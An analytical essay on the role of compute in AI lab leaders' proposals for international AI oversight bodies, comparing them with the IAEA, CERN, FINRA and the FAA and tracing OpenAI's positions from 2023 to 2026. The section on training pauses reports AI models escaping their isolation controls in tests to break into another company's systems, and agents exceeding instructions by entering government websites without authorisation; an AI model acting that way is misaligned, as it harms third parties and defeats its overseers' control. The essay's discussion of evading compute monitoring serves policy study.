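# The role of compute in AI lab leaders' proposals for international oversight bodies

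## What compute is, and what an oversight body could do with it

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models, and also the chips and data centres that supply it. Since 2023 the heads of three leading AI companies have each called for a body to oversee the most powerful models. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which Sam Altman wrote with Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, suggested that AI far beyond human ability would eventually need "something like an IAEA", the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led standards body modelled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026). He has also favoured a joint research project named after CERN, the European physics laboratory. Dario Amodei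 of Anthropic argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that the United States should regulate AI much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft.

According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), all three want the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach, and all three target frontier models, the few at or near the highest level of capability at a given time.

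It is hard to tell how much lab leaders' plans depend on compute, because a proposal that mentions compute could give an agency very different amounts of power. The agency might only use compute to decide which models its rules cover. It might also send inspectors to count chips, or arrange for developers that break the rules to lose access to chips.

### Why compute attracts regulators

To train a model, a developer feeds data through a learning algorithm that gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Each arithmetic step is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the usual measure of a training run is its total FLOP. The research group Epoch estimated the total for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵, a 2 followed by 25 zeros.

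A model also depends on data and algorithms, but both are information, which is easy to copy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives the example of the RSA encryption algorithm, which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. By contrast, two users cannot have the same processing time on the same chip, and whoever holds the chip can unplug it.

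The other attractions follow from the scale of frontier training. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, a large AI cluster held tens of thousands of chips and drew up to dozens of megawatts, in a building that could cover several football fields. Such a building needs permits and a power supply, so officials tend to know about it. Chips also come with published specifications, so anyone who knows how many a site holds can estimate what it can do. Very few firms make these chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors. (These market shares date from 2020 to 2023.) A rule for data-centre AI chips would not affect most computing, because Sastry and colleagues estimate that they made up less than 1% of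 the high-end chips produced in 2022.

An example shows how the numbers fit together. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of about 990 trillion operations a second, or 9.9 × 10¹⁴. Chips in a real training run spend part of their time waiting for data from one another, so suppose that each manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of the peak. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on 10,000 such chips:

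time = 10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The power follows in the same way. A server with eight of these chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, a little under 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Allowing for some overheads, such as cooling and networking, brings this to roughly 1.4 kilowatts:

power = 10,000 × 1.4 kW = 14 MW

That is about as much electricity as ten thousand American homes use. The run takes close to 7 million chip-hours, which would cost around $39 million at the cloud price Sastry and colleagues assumed, $5.60 per chip-hour.

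An inspector who knows that a site ran 10,000 H100s for 29 days can calculate that it performed at most 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because no chip can exceed its peak speed. The developer's records might show a lower total, but a higher one would be false. A developer might avoid notice by using fewer chips for longer. A thousand H100s could complete the same run in about 290 days while drawing only 1.4 megawatts, which is a much less conspicuous load. Each new generation of chips is faster, so the number of chips an inspector would need to look for keeps falling.

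A satellite image may show that a data centre exists, and a power bill may show that it is busy, but neither shows whether the chips are training a frontier model, answering customers' questions or doing something unrelated to AI. Finding that out requires the owner's cooperation or a device on the premises that reports what the chips are doing.

### Trigger, object of monitoring, lever

Compute can play three roles in an oversight regime, and they differ mainly in how much authority the overseer needs.

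As a **trigger**, compute determines whom a rule covers. A legislature might require safety tests for every model trained with more than a certain number of FLOP. Once a model passes that threshold, the rest of the scheme concerns the model itself: what it can do, how well its developer guards it, and whether it is fit for release. In a footnote, Sastry and colleagues distinguish thresholds on training compute from the governance of hardware. Compute is only a trigger if another measure, such as a benchmark score, could replace the threshold and leave the rest of the scheme intact. Amodei's testing rule starts from a compute threshold and Hassabis's from benchmarks, but both then require an examination of the model.

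Compute can be an **object of monitoring** for an oversight body. Sastry and colleagues describe options that include an international registry of AI chips, compulsory reports from cloud companies about large customers, and technical methods for checking what kind of work a cluster is doing without exposing its contents. The registry is a form of chip tracking, which means recording where advanced chips are and who holds them. Between states, the information from all these methods supports verification, which *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines as any process by which the parties to an agreement can assess each other's compliance. The word "inspection" can mislead, because a visit to a data centre to count chips, an audit of a company's training records and a test of a finished model are all inspections, but only the first examines compute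 directly.

An authority can use compute as a **lever** by capping it, withholding it or shutting it off. The United States already does this when it restricts sales of advanced chips to China. Sastry and colleagues sketch more precise methods. Manufacturers could limit the speed at which chips exchange data, so that nobody could join too many of them into one large cluster. Chips could carry a mechanism that lets an authority disable them remotely. Several parties could also each hold part of the permission for a large training run, so that none could start it alone. In 2024 these were more ideas for research than working tools. Restricting compute can work without the developer's consent, but cutting supply stops harmless work along with dangerous work and gives those cut off a reason to smuggle chips or build their own supply chain.

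A single regime could use compute in all three roles, with a threshold to identify large developers, a registry to track their chips, and a way to cut off compute to anyone who cheats. But agreeing to the threshold does not commit anyone to the other two. A threshold requires only a number and honest reporting. Monitoring requires a right of access to private and perhaps military facilities, and using compute as a lever requires power over someone else's property, possibly in another country.

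Four questions help to show which of these a given proposal really contains:

1. What does the body measure: FLOP, chips, electricity, or the abilities of the model itself?
2. Who takes the measurement: the developer, an auditor, a government or an international inspectorate?
3. What follows when a developer crosses the line? The answer could be a report, a test, a delay or a ban.
4. What happens to a party that refuses to take part, or takes part and then cheats?

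Proposals tend to be clearer about what to limit than about how to enforce the limits. In November 2026, for instance, Altman and Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on shared limits to capability and measure it by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say who would check that companies complied or what would happen if one did not.

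### How the four borrowed institutions get compliance

The **IAEA**, founded in 1957, works by accounting for nuclear material. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and must accept IAEA safeguards, the technical checks by which the agency confirms that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Each state declares its uranium, plutonium and thorium and reports on their movements. Inspectors then compare each facility's records with the state's reports, and count, weigh and sample the material to confirm it is there. The IAEA likens this to a bank audit. Inspectors also check that each plant matches its declared design and wipe surfaces to collect dust, because traces of enriched uranium can reveal undeclared work. Between visits, the agency monitors sites with cameras, seals and satellite images. It has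 a core of just over 275 inspectors to cover 190 states and more than 1,300 facilities and other locations.

The agency has much less power over what happens next. Under Article XII of the IAEA Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a group of member states. The Board calls on the offender to remedy the violation and reports it to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the offender does not comply, the Board can cut off the agency's assistance and ask for the return of materials it supplied, and the General Conference of members can suspend a persistent violator's membership privileges. Those penalties mean little to a state that no longer wants the agency's help. Anything stronger is up to the Security Council. Global Issues' *Monitoring Iran and promoting peaceful nuclear use* (2025)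 explains that a referral there may lead to diplomatic pressure, sanctions or calls for further talks.

The Board has rarely found a state in non-compliance. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2022) counted six cases up to 2022. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025, and in September 2026 it voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to send the matter to the Security Council (The Express Tribune, 2026). Russia and China, which can both veto action in the Council, voted against. A determined state can still build a nuclear weapon, as North Korea showed when it tested one in 2006. North Korea had left the agency in 1994 and has also expelled inspectors, a precedent that Quartz raised against Altman's idea within days of its publication.

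Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, only states without nuclear weapons must accept full safeguards. The five states it recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, open only the civilian facilities they choose to offer. An AI agency on the same terms would have little power over the two countries where most leading AI companies are based.

European governments founded **CERN** in 1954 to build physics equipment that none of them could afford alone. According to Chatham House, member states pay for the laboratory and govern it through a council in which each has one vote. They stay together because they want to use the machines. The council can exclude a participant, and it suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, but it has no authority over what physicists do elsewhere. In an AI version, members would pool compute by sharing a very large cluster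 of chips. A company or country could still carry on with its own cluster unless some other body stopped it.

FINRA, a private non-profit organisation funded by its members' fees, regulates American brokerage firms. Its tasks include writing and enforcing rules, licensing securities professionals and watching the markets for manipulation, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join, and FINRA can fine, suspend or expel members. Expulsion would put most of them out of business. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, notes that FINRA does this under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency. An industry body without that legal backing could only ask firms to cooperate.

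The **FAA** is a government agency that acts before a product reaches the public. A manufacturer must show that a new design meets the agency's safety standards, and each aircraft then needs its own certificate of airworthiness before it may legally fly. Manufacturers do much of the testing themselves, and the FAA even authorises some of their employees to check compliance on its behalf. The agency can also withdraw permission later. In March 2019, it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for about 20 months after two crashes had killed 346 people. Foreign manufacturers must also satisfy the FAA to sell to American airlines, which gives a national regulator some influence abroad.

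FINRA and the FAA can compel obedience because a national government controls entry to a valuable market. Their direct power is limited to that market, so a developer that never seeks American customers has little to fear from either model. The IAEA reaches much further across borders, but it depends on the consent of states and the politics of the Security Council. It is also the only one of the four whose method relies on tracking a physical ingredient, so compute matters most in the comparison with the IAEA.

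### What would have to take the place of uranium

IAEA safeguards aim at the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", according to the standard agreement quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. This is a demanding standard for any AI equivalent. It requires an essential material that inspectors can find and measure, a quantity that counts as significant, and enough time between diversion and harm for somebody to act.

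Chips meet the first condition fairly well. Training a frontier model requires a great many of them, and their supply is in some respects easier to monitor than that of nuclear equipment. Sastry and colleagues report that each of the sensitive goods on the international nuclear export-control lists has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas some steps in making an advanced chip depend on a single company. But chips give off no radiation, so border guards cannot detect them with a Geiger counter, and computation leaves no physical residue that would show inspectors what a cluster was used for.

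The same paper acknowledges that a chip is closer to a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, than to uranium itself, and that a data centre is closer to an enrichment plant. The data centre takes in data and produces a set of model weights. This suggests that an AI agency would have to keep separate records of the chips and the computation they perform. The FLOP is the natural unit for measuring that computation.

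It is harder to set a compute equivalent of the IAEA's "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material from which a state could make one bomb. The IAEA uses 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form. These figures are fairly stable because they depend on physics. No law of nature fixes the number of FLOP at which a model becomes dangerous, and better algorithms keep lowering the number that a given ability requires, so an AI agency would need to revise its figure repeatedly.

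The biggest difference is in what the process produces. Enriched uranium is a heavy, detectable substance that a state must still guard, move and build into a weapon, and knowing how to design a bomb has often not been enough to get one. Model weights are a file, and once a developer publishes them or a thief takes them, people with moderate expertise can run the model on a small fraction of the chips that trained it. Chips can therefore stand in for nuclear material only until training ends, so an agency that relied on them would have to detect a forbidden run while it was under way. Nuclear inspectors use the term "breakout time" for the shortest period in which a state could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The equivalent for training a 10²⁵ FLOP model at the 10,000-chip site above is 29 days, whereas the IAEA has typically reported on Iran, one of the countries it watches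 most closely, once a quarter.

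## Sam Altman: from an atomic-agency model to shared limits on capability

Altman's case for an international body starts from how capable AI might become. In May 2023, he, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* that within ten years AI systems could exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They thought technology this powerful might threaten humanity's existence, so governments could not wait for a disaster before writing rules. They also expected it to improve life so much that giving it up would be a serious loss.

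A company that slows down alone loses ground to competitors that do not, and shared rules would remove that disadvantage. The rules could apply only to the handful of developers working at the frontier, so start-ups and open-source projects could carry on without licences or audits. Frontier developers are hard to hide because they need so many chips and so much electricity.

Much of this argument depends on compute, which is the main reason to believe an international body could find the projects it is supposed to oversee. Altman has repeated the rest of the argument many times since, but he mostly leaves compute out when he discusses oversight. OpenAI now discusses compute chiefly as an American advantage to protect.

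### Early 2023: a cap on compute and a licence

In February 2023, Altman wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay on OpenAI's website, that the most advanced efforts might at some point need to agree to "limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models". He also suggested that independent reviewers might examine a developer's plans before it began to train a new system.

Such an agreement would slow progress by limiting compute, and developers would apply the limits themselves. It would not fix the rate of progress, because compute is only one source of it. Suppose developers agree to no more than double their largest training run each year, while better algorithms halve the compute needed for any given ability each year. After three years, the largest run could be 8 times its original size, but it would achieve as much as a run 64 times the original size would have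 with the old algorithms.

In testimony to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 16 May 2023, Altman proposed a new American agency that would license AI efforts above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the licence of a developer that broke safety standards. He said that a compute threshold would be the easiest way to decide which models needed a licence, although the number would have to change as algorithms improved. He would have preferred to list the abilities that bring a model under the rules, which he considered harder but more accurate.

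Altman gave chips a larger role when the discussion turned to other countries. He cited the IAEA as a precedent and conceded that an international scheme sounded impractical. But he argued that the United States could set standards that other countries would have to adopt, because of the chip supply chain and the small number of competitive processors. This argument for using compute as leverage between states is still his clearest explanation of why a foreign government might comply.

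### *Governance of superintelligence*

The post, which appeared six days after the Senate hearing, proposed an international authority over any effort above a "capability (or resources like compute) threshold". The wording keeps capability as the main test and compute as a substitute, as at the hearing. But an "effort" may not have produced a model to test yet, so to act before training finished, an authority would have to rely on resources.

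The authority would be able to inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, restrict how widely they deployed a model, and set how securely they had to keep it. Most of these powers concern the model and the company. The list ends with "etc.", but it does not mention entering data centres to count chips or forbidding a training run. On training runs, the international body would have been weaker than the licensing agency Altman had just described to the Senate, which could have withdrawn a developer's permission to operate.

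Altman and his co-authors returned to compute in a single sentence about feasibility, writing that tracking compute and energy use "could go a long way" and gave them some hope that the idea was implementable. Tracking energy as well makes sense because a cluster's power consumption gives an outsider a rough check on the owner's account of its chips. But they did not say how much compute would count, who would do the tracking, or what would happen to a developer that hid a cluster.

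They suggested that companies begin by voluntarily adopting parts of what the agency might one day require, and that individual countries could then put those parts into law. During the voluntary stage, any tracking would presumably rely on companies reporting their own compute use. Independent checks would come later, although developers with something to hide are the least likely to report accurate figures voluntarily.

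The post also changed the growth limit that Altman had floated in February. It suggested that leading developers could agree, with the new organisation's backing, to limit how fast *capability* at the frontier grew each year. The alternative was a joint project, set up by major governments, that many existing efforts would join. A limit on capability is closer to what worries people, but it is harder to follow. A developer can calculate the FLOP of a planned run before it starts, but it can only predict what the resulting model will be able to do, so it may discover only after training that it has broken the limit. The post gave no unit for capability. OpenAI did not put one forward for the purpose until November 2026, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity.

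Altman and his co-authors rejected a complete halt, arguing that stopping superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime". Even this might fail, they said, because the cost of building superintelligence falls every year and the number of organisations trying keeps rising. The same trends would also weaken the authority they had proposed. If a dangerous ability takes less compute each year, it will eventually be within reach of projects too small for the authority to notice.

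A reasonable defence is that the authority would only have to watch the leading labs, whose clusters would stay large, and that delaying them would give researchers time to make the technology safe. This defence works for a limit on the speed of progress, but not for a lasting ban on a particular ability. Enforcing such a ban would require inspectors to look for smaller and smaller clusters, until they had something close to the surveillance the proposal was meant to avoid.

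The post also proposed that the authority focus on existential risk and leave matters such as what an AI may say to individual countries. Models below a "significant capability threshold" would not need licences or audits.

### 2024 and 2025: from hardware costs to national advantage

Altman described the threshold in dollars on the *All-In* podcast in May 2024. He said he favoured an international agency to ensure the most powerful systems underwent reasonable safety testing, and would be comfortable with a rule covering only models trained on computers costing more than $10 billion, or perhaps $100 billion. He wanted an agency to manage the details because he expected any detailed statute to be out of date within a year.

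That threshold was very high for the time. Nvidia's H100 chip sold for roughly $30,000, so the 10,000 chips in the earlier example of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run would have cost about $300 million. A developer could have bought more than 300,000 of them before reaching $10 billion, not counting buildings and networking. A cost threshold makes it easy for start-ups to tell that they are exempt. But the same money buys more computation every year, so a fixed sum would exempt larger and larger training runs.

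Two months later, Altman wrote about compute as a source of national strength. *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (Ma, 2024) summarised an article in which he urged the United States to lead a coalition against authoritarian governments. He called for much more infrastructure, from data centres to power plants, and for a policy on AI exports and foreign investment. He pointed to the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit body that coordinates internet addresses and has no inspectors, as a model for setting global norms. He also suggested a fund to help countries expand their computing capacity if they committed to democratic rules for AI, which would have made compute a reward for cooperation.

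Altman later opposed prior approval. In May 2025 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that it would be "disastrous" for American leadership if companies needed the government's permission to release powerful AI. Two years earlier he had asked the Senate for a licensing agency. He had meant the licence for systems well beyond those of 2023, so the two positions are not strictly contradictory. But a licence is a form of prior approval, and OpenAI's later proposals have explicitly avoided giving any agency that power.

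In its 2025 submission to the White House on an AI action plan, OpenAI proposed giving developers freedom in return for following "clear, common-sense technical standards" and accepting responsibility when they did not. That November, in *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI distinguished AI at about the current level, which it thought should face minimal new regulation, from superintelligence. It no longer based the degree of oversight on compute. For superintelligence, it recommended shared standards among frontier developers and public oversight in proportion to capability, according to Rediff's *OpenAI WARNS Of Superintelligence Risks* (2025).

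### The first half of 2026: an American-led forum

Altman returned to the nuclear comparison on 19 February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. QOSHE's *OpenAI's Altman* (2026) reports that he told the audience the world "urgently" needed to regulate AI. Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) quotes him as saying that the world might need "something like an IAEA" to coordinate internationally and especially to respond quickly as circumstances changed. He had used almost the same wording in 2023, but for an agency that would inspect and restrict. In New Delhi he emphasised coordination and speed, neither of which requires tracking anyone's chips.

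Altman warned that people might use open-source biological models to create pathogens, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman*. Compute tracking would also mostly miss this danger, because a registry of large clusters will not find people who run published weights on modest hardware. Altman's answer was resilience, meaning that society should prepare defences against misuse as well as try to prevent it.

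OpenAI was meanwhile buying as much compute as it could. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote in April that the company's "huge amounts" of computing purchases and its plans for data centres around the world were necessary for universal prosperity. He also expected periods in which OpenAI would have to work with governments and international agencies to solve serious safety problems before going further. Both aims may be sincere, but they conflict in practice. Spreading cheap compute widely helps more people use AI, but it also multiplies the sites that an inspectorate would have to watch.

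In May OpenAI backed a global body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). The body would develop safety benchmarks, share information about risks and coordinate policy on high-risk uses. Including China addresses a weakness of any agreement among American companies, which would leave out Chinese ones. But neither government would learn from this work how the other country's data centres were being used.

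The following month, OpenAI gave its most detailed account of compute in a plan for American law. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) asked Congress to strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests frontier models. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend changes, but it could not block a release. If it missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Large developers would also hire independent auditors every year and face enforceable consequences if they broke the rules on transparency, reporting and safety.

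Under the blueprint's heading "Protect America's compute advantage", OpenAI wanted tighter export controls, fewer loopholes, and investment in chips and energy. It argued that a strategic reserve of computing capacity would let the United States evaluate, govern and deploy frontier systems when national security required it. It also called leadership in compute a "frontier safety strategy". CAISI would also need access to classified computers for its tests.

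Export controls are a serious use of compute as a lever, and one of the few levers that already exist. But a national government would be using them to limit other countries. Nothing in that part of the blueprint would allow outsiders to check how much compute an American developer used. The controls also make it harder to persuade China to sign an agreement, because it would be joining a body led by the government that restricts its supply of chips.

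The blueprint comes closest to international verification when it discusses AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several countries have set up to study and test advanced models. OpenAI suggested that the network of institutes could, over time, develop the methods and confidence-building measures governments would need to judge whether agreed safeguards were working. OpenAI did not specify the methods, which could in principle include checks on data centres.

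At the G7 summit in France in June, Altman told leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Governments Must Lead on AI Governance*. He followed this with a *Financial Times* article on 1 July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) describes his plan for a forum of government representatives, independent experts and others that would set standards, analyse risks and act as "a governance mechanism over the labs". He cited aviation rules, financial standards and the IAEA as models.

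The forum would also make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". Altman thus proposed access to AI as an incentive to comply, though his wording leaves open whether "the technology" means models, chips or both. Either way, the incentive would affect countries unevenly. A state with no frontier developer could lose a great deal by staying out, whereas China and American developers already have their own models. SiliconANGLE pointed out that compliance would also be hard to verify, because developers train frontier models in data centres that outsiders can barely see into.

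### The training pauses as an argument for shared rules

Events at OpenAI then gave Altman a practical example of the problem. During internal cybersecurity tests in July, OpenAI's models escaped the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave a further reason for the pause: early evidence suggested that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack ability in the company's safety rules.

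*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 11 September Altman was discussing a voluntary pause that rival developers would join. Later that month OpenAI again stopped training its most advanced models, after disclosing further cases in which AI agents exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without authorisation. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

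OpenAI later cited the September pause in support of common rules. In a passage that Constantin quoted, it wrote that it had stopped "at a real competitive cost" and that cautious developers needed shared rules so that others did not leave them behind. The pause is fairly good evidence that a developer can slow down without an international agency. It is weaker evidence of how much a developer loses by doing so, and OpenAI gave no figure in that passage. OpenAI also had an obvious commercial motive, since a company that has stopped training gains if its rivals have to stop as well. That motive does not defeat the argument, because if caution puts a company at a disadvantage, even a sincere one will find it hard to stay cautious for long on its own.

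A joint pause is also where compute monitoring would be most useful. Before joining one, a rival would want to know that OpenAI had really paused. Power use would not show this, because a developer can move chips from training to serving customers. Siddiqui reported that heavy use of Astra had forced OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to save capacity for existing ones. With that much demand, its data centres might have looked just as busy during a pause as before it.

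### September 2026: standards, and what it means to verify them

On 9 September, OpenAI's policy chief set out the company's position in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He asked for mandatory national rules based on capability, and for international standards on when and how development should slow or stop. The rules should apply only to the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" building the most capable systems. This phrase suggests resources as a way to identify the laboratories, but Lehane gave no compute threshold. He also called for more monitoring, by which he meant developers watching their own models for behaviour that violates human intentions, not anyone watching the developers' chips.

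OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* followed on 21 September. It focused on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the research that produces more capable AI systems. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* that OpenAI wanted the United States to lead the work through CAISI, together with national industry bodies and a network of safety institutes in ten other countries. China was not among the ten, though the proposal came just after American and Chinese officials discussed notifying each other of dangerous AI incidents, according to Curi (2026) in *OpenAI proposes new ways to track AI misalignment risks*. Ruberry (2026) also linked the proposal to Washington's tentative approach to Beijing in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*.

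The proposal listed three subjects for standards: how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, including how much research AI does on its own inside a company; human oversight, such as which automated research processes should bring in a human reviewer immediately; and how to classify, track and report incidents. The list does not include chips, total compute or inspection of data centres. The standards would cover frontier models as measured by capability benchmarks.

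OpenAI's proposal, as Constantin described it, did not include compute under the first heading, but it could have. The share of a company's chips that AI systems use to run experiments without human direction might be a good measure of automated research, and a developer could calculate it from records it already keeps.

OpenAI said the standards would not be "licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and each government would decide whether and how to put them into law. This makes the plan much easier for governments to accept, but it also means that a country could join the discussions and adopt none of the standards without breaking any rule. The company compared the arrangement to aviation and financial stability, where countries share technical standards and keep their own authority. In aviation, however, national regulators can refuse to let an aircraft fly.

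Altman took the proposal to the UN Security Council on 23 September, at a meeting France had convened. According to the Security Council Report, cited in Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026), it was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Altman said no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%. He said OpenAI had slowed down alone before and would do so again, but that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions by themselves.

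Altman asked for common standards for testing capabilities, assessing risks and preserving human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. He also wanted rapid incident reporting and secure channels between governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts. Verification here means judging the results of tests that everyone runs in the same way. Common tests help because if two countries measure a model's hacking ability differently, neither can tell whether the other's developers have kept a promise.

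The measures that Stanciuc reported are not enough to catch a developer that hides a model. IAEA inspectors can count nuclear material for themselves, whereas a shared AI test shows only how a submitted model performed. None of the measures involves chips, compute or visits to data centres, or gives the Security Council the role it has in nuclear disputes.

Altman also told the Council that companies should not train models unless they could make a strong case that the models would stay under human control. This goes further than the written standards because it applies before there is a model to test. Whoever enforced it would need to know that a large training run was about to start, which the tracking of compute and energy in the 2023 version might have shown.

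### November 2026: limits on capability

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* had promised concrete proposals soon for slowing development. It said that this pacing would combine collective action by frontier developers with government measures to change incentives and help with monitoring and coordination. According to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, Altman also took employees through three ideas that the industry had discussed. The article said OpenAI would probably find it difficult to get all the frontier developers to agree.

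Altman and Brockman then published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November. They wrote that competition drives progress and helps prevent concentration of power, and that countries increasingly see the most capable systems as vital to their security. But they thought humanity also had an interest in limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

They proposed two principles: there should be limits, which could change over time, on how far AI exceeds human intelligence, and developers should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold. They said the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. In a statement accompanying the post, quoted by Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Altman said that the limits could rise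 as confidence in safety measures increased and human abilities grew.

Neither principle mentions compute, and the suggested measure, perplexity, is a property of the model. The second principle brings back something like a licence, which OpenAI had avoided since 2025, because it forbids a developer to go further until it has demonstrated adequate safeguards. But a licence needs an official who can refuse it, and Altman and Brockman did not say who would judge the demonstration.

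Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the post, called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on the principles, because a limit that loosens with evidence still applies until there is evidence. The criticism is fairer about their immediate effect. They include no starting level, no way to check compliance and no penalty, so a developer could endorse both without changing its plans.

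### The 2023 and 2026 versions compared

The answers to the four questions from the previous section show what has changed. The 2026 column treats the September standards and the November limits as one scheme, though OpenAI has not formally combined them.

| Question | May 2023 | September to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What does the body measure? | Capability, or resources such as compute, with tracking of compute and energy | Capability benchmarks, automated research and incidents; perplexity for the limits |
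| Who takes the measurement? | Eventually an international authority, though nobody in particular has the job of tracking compute | Safety institutes and industry bodies help to set the methods; nobody in particular checks the limits |
| What follows when a developer crosses the line? | Inspection, audits, safety tests, and restrictions on deployment and security | Each government decides whether the standards become law; under the limits, the developer must demonstrate safeguards before going further |
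| What happens to a party that refuses or cheats? | No stated penalty | No stated penalty |

The later version is more specific about what developers should measure and report. It also addresses AI research done by AI systems themselves, a danger the 2023 post did not discuss. But it drops the international authority with its own power to inspect, and no other institution takes over that job. OpenAI is not unusual in this respect. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) examined recent statements by five major developers and described them as a variety of proposals without clear rules.

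There are good reasons to base the threshold on capability rather than compute. Altman gave the main one in 2023, when he told the Senate that capability was the more accurate measure, and faster algorithms have strengthened his point. But compute is still useful for monitoring. A regulator could decide which models to cover by their abilities and keep a register of large clusters to learn that those models exist. OpenAI's 2023 post outlined this combination.

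Without the register, the 2026 proposals depend much more on the developer's cooperation. Benchmark results, perplexity scores and incident reports all come from the company. If a developer secretly trained a model above the agreed limit, it could leave that model out of its reports. The chips and electricity would be harder to conceal, and an outsider might notice them even if nobody at the company came forward.

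## Demis Hassabis: a CERN for AGI and a US-led standards body

In interviews since 2023, Hassabis has described a joint international laboratory for the last steps to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain. In July 2026 he published a quite different plan, for an American standards body that would test models before their release. The laboratory would need one of the world's largest chip clusters, and it could set the pace of AGI development only if nobody else had a comparable cluster. The standards body could do most of its work without knowing how much compute anyone had used.

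### What Hassabis proposed in interviews, 2023 to 2026

Hassabis told the *Guardian* in October 2023, shortly before Britain hosted a summit on AI safety, that oversight could start with a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research and has no power over anyone's emissions (Milmo, 2023, *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis*). In a passage that Slashdot quoted, he added that he would eventually like "a Cern for AI safety" to do research internationally, and that there might one day also be an equivalent of the IAEA, "which actually audits these things". He placed audits last in this sequence and was least definite about them.

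By 2024, Hassabis was describing a CERN for AI as the best path for the final few years before AGI, a more ambitious role than he had earlier proposed for the laboratory. To take the last steps to AGI, it would have to train the most capable models itself, whereas a laboratory that only studied safety could use models trained by others.

Hassabis's fuller design also includes an agency like the IAEA to watch for unsafe projects, and a forum like the United Nations where countries would decide how to use the technology. Compute would matter most to the monitoring agency, which would have to find dangerous projects before they had produced a model to test. Hassabis has not explained how the agency would find them.

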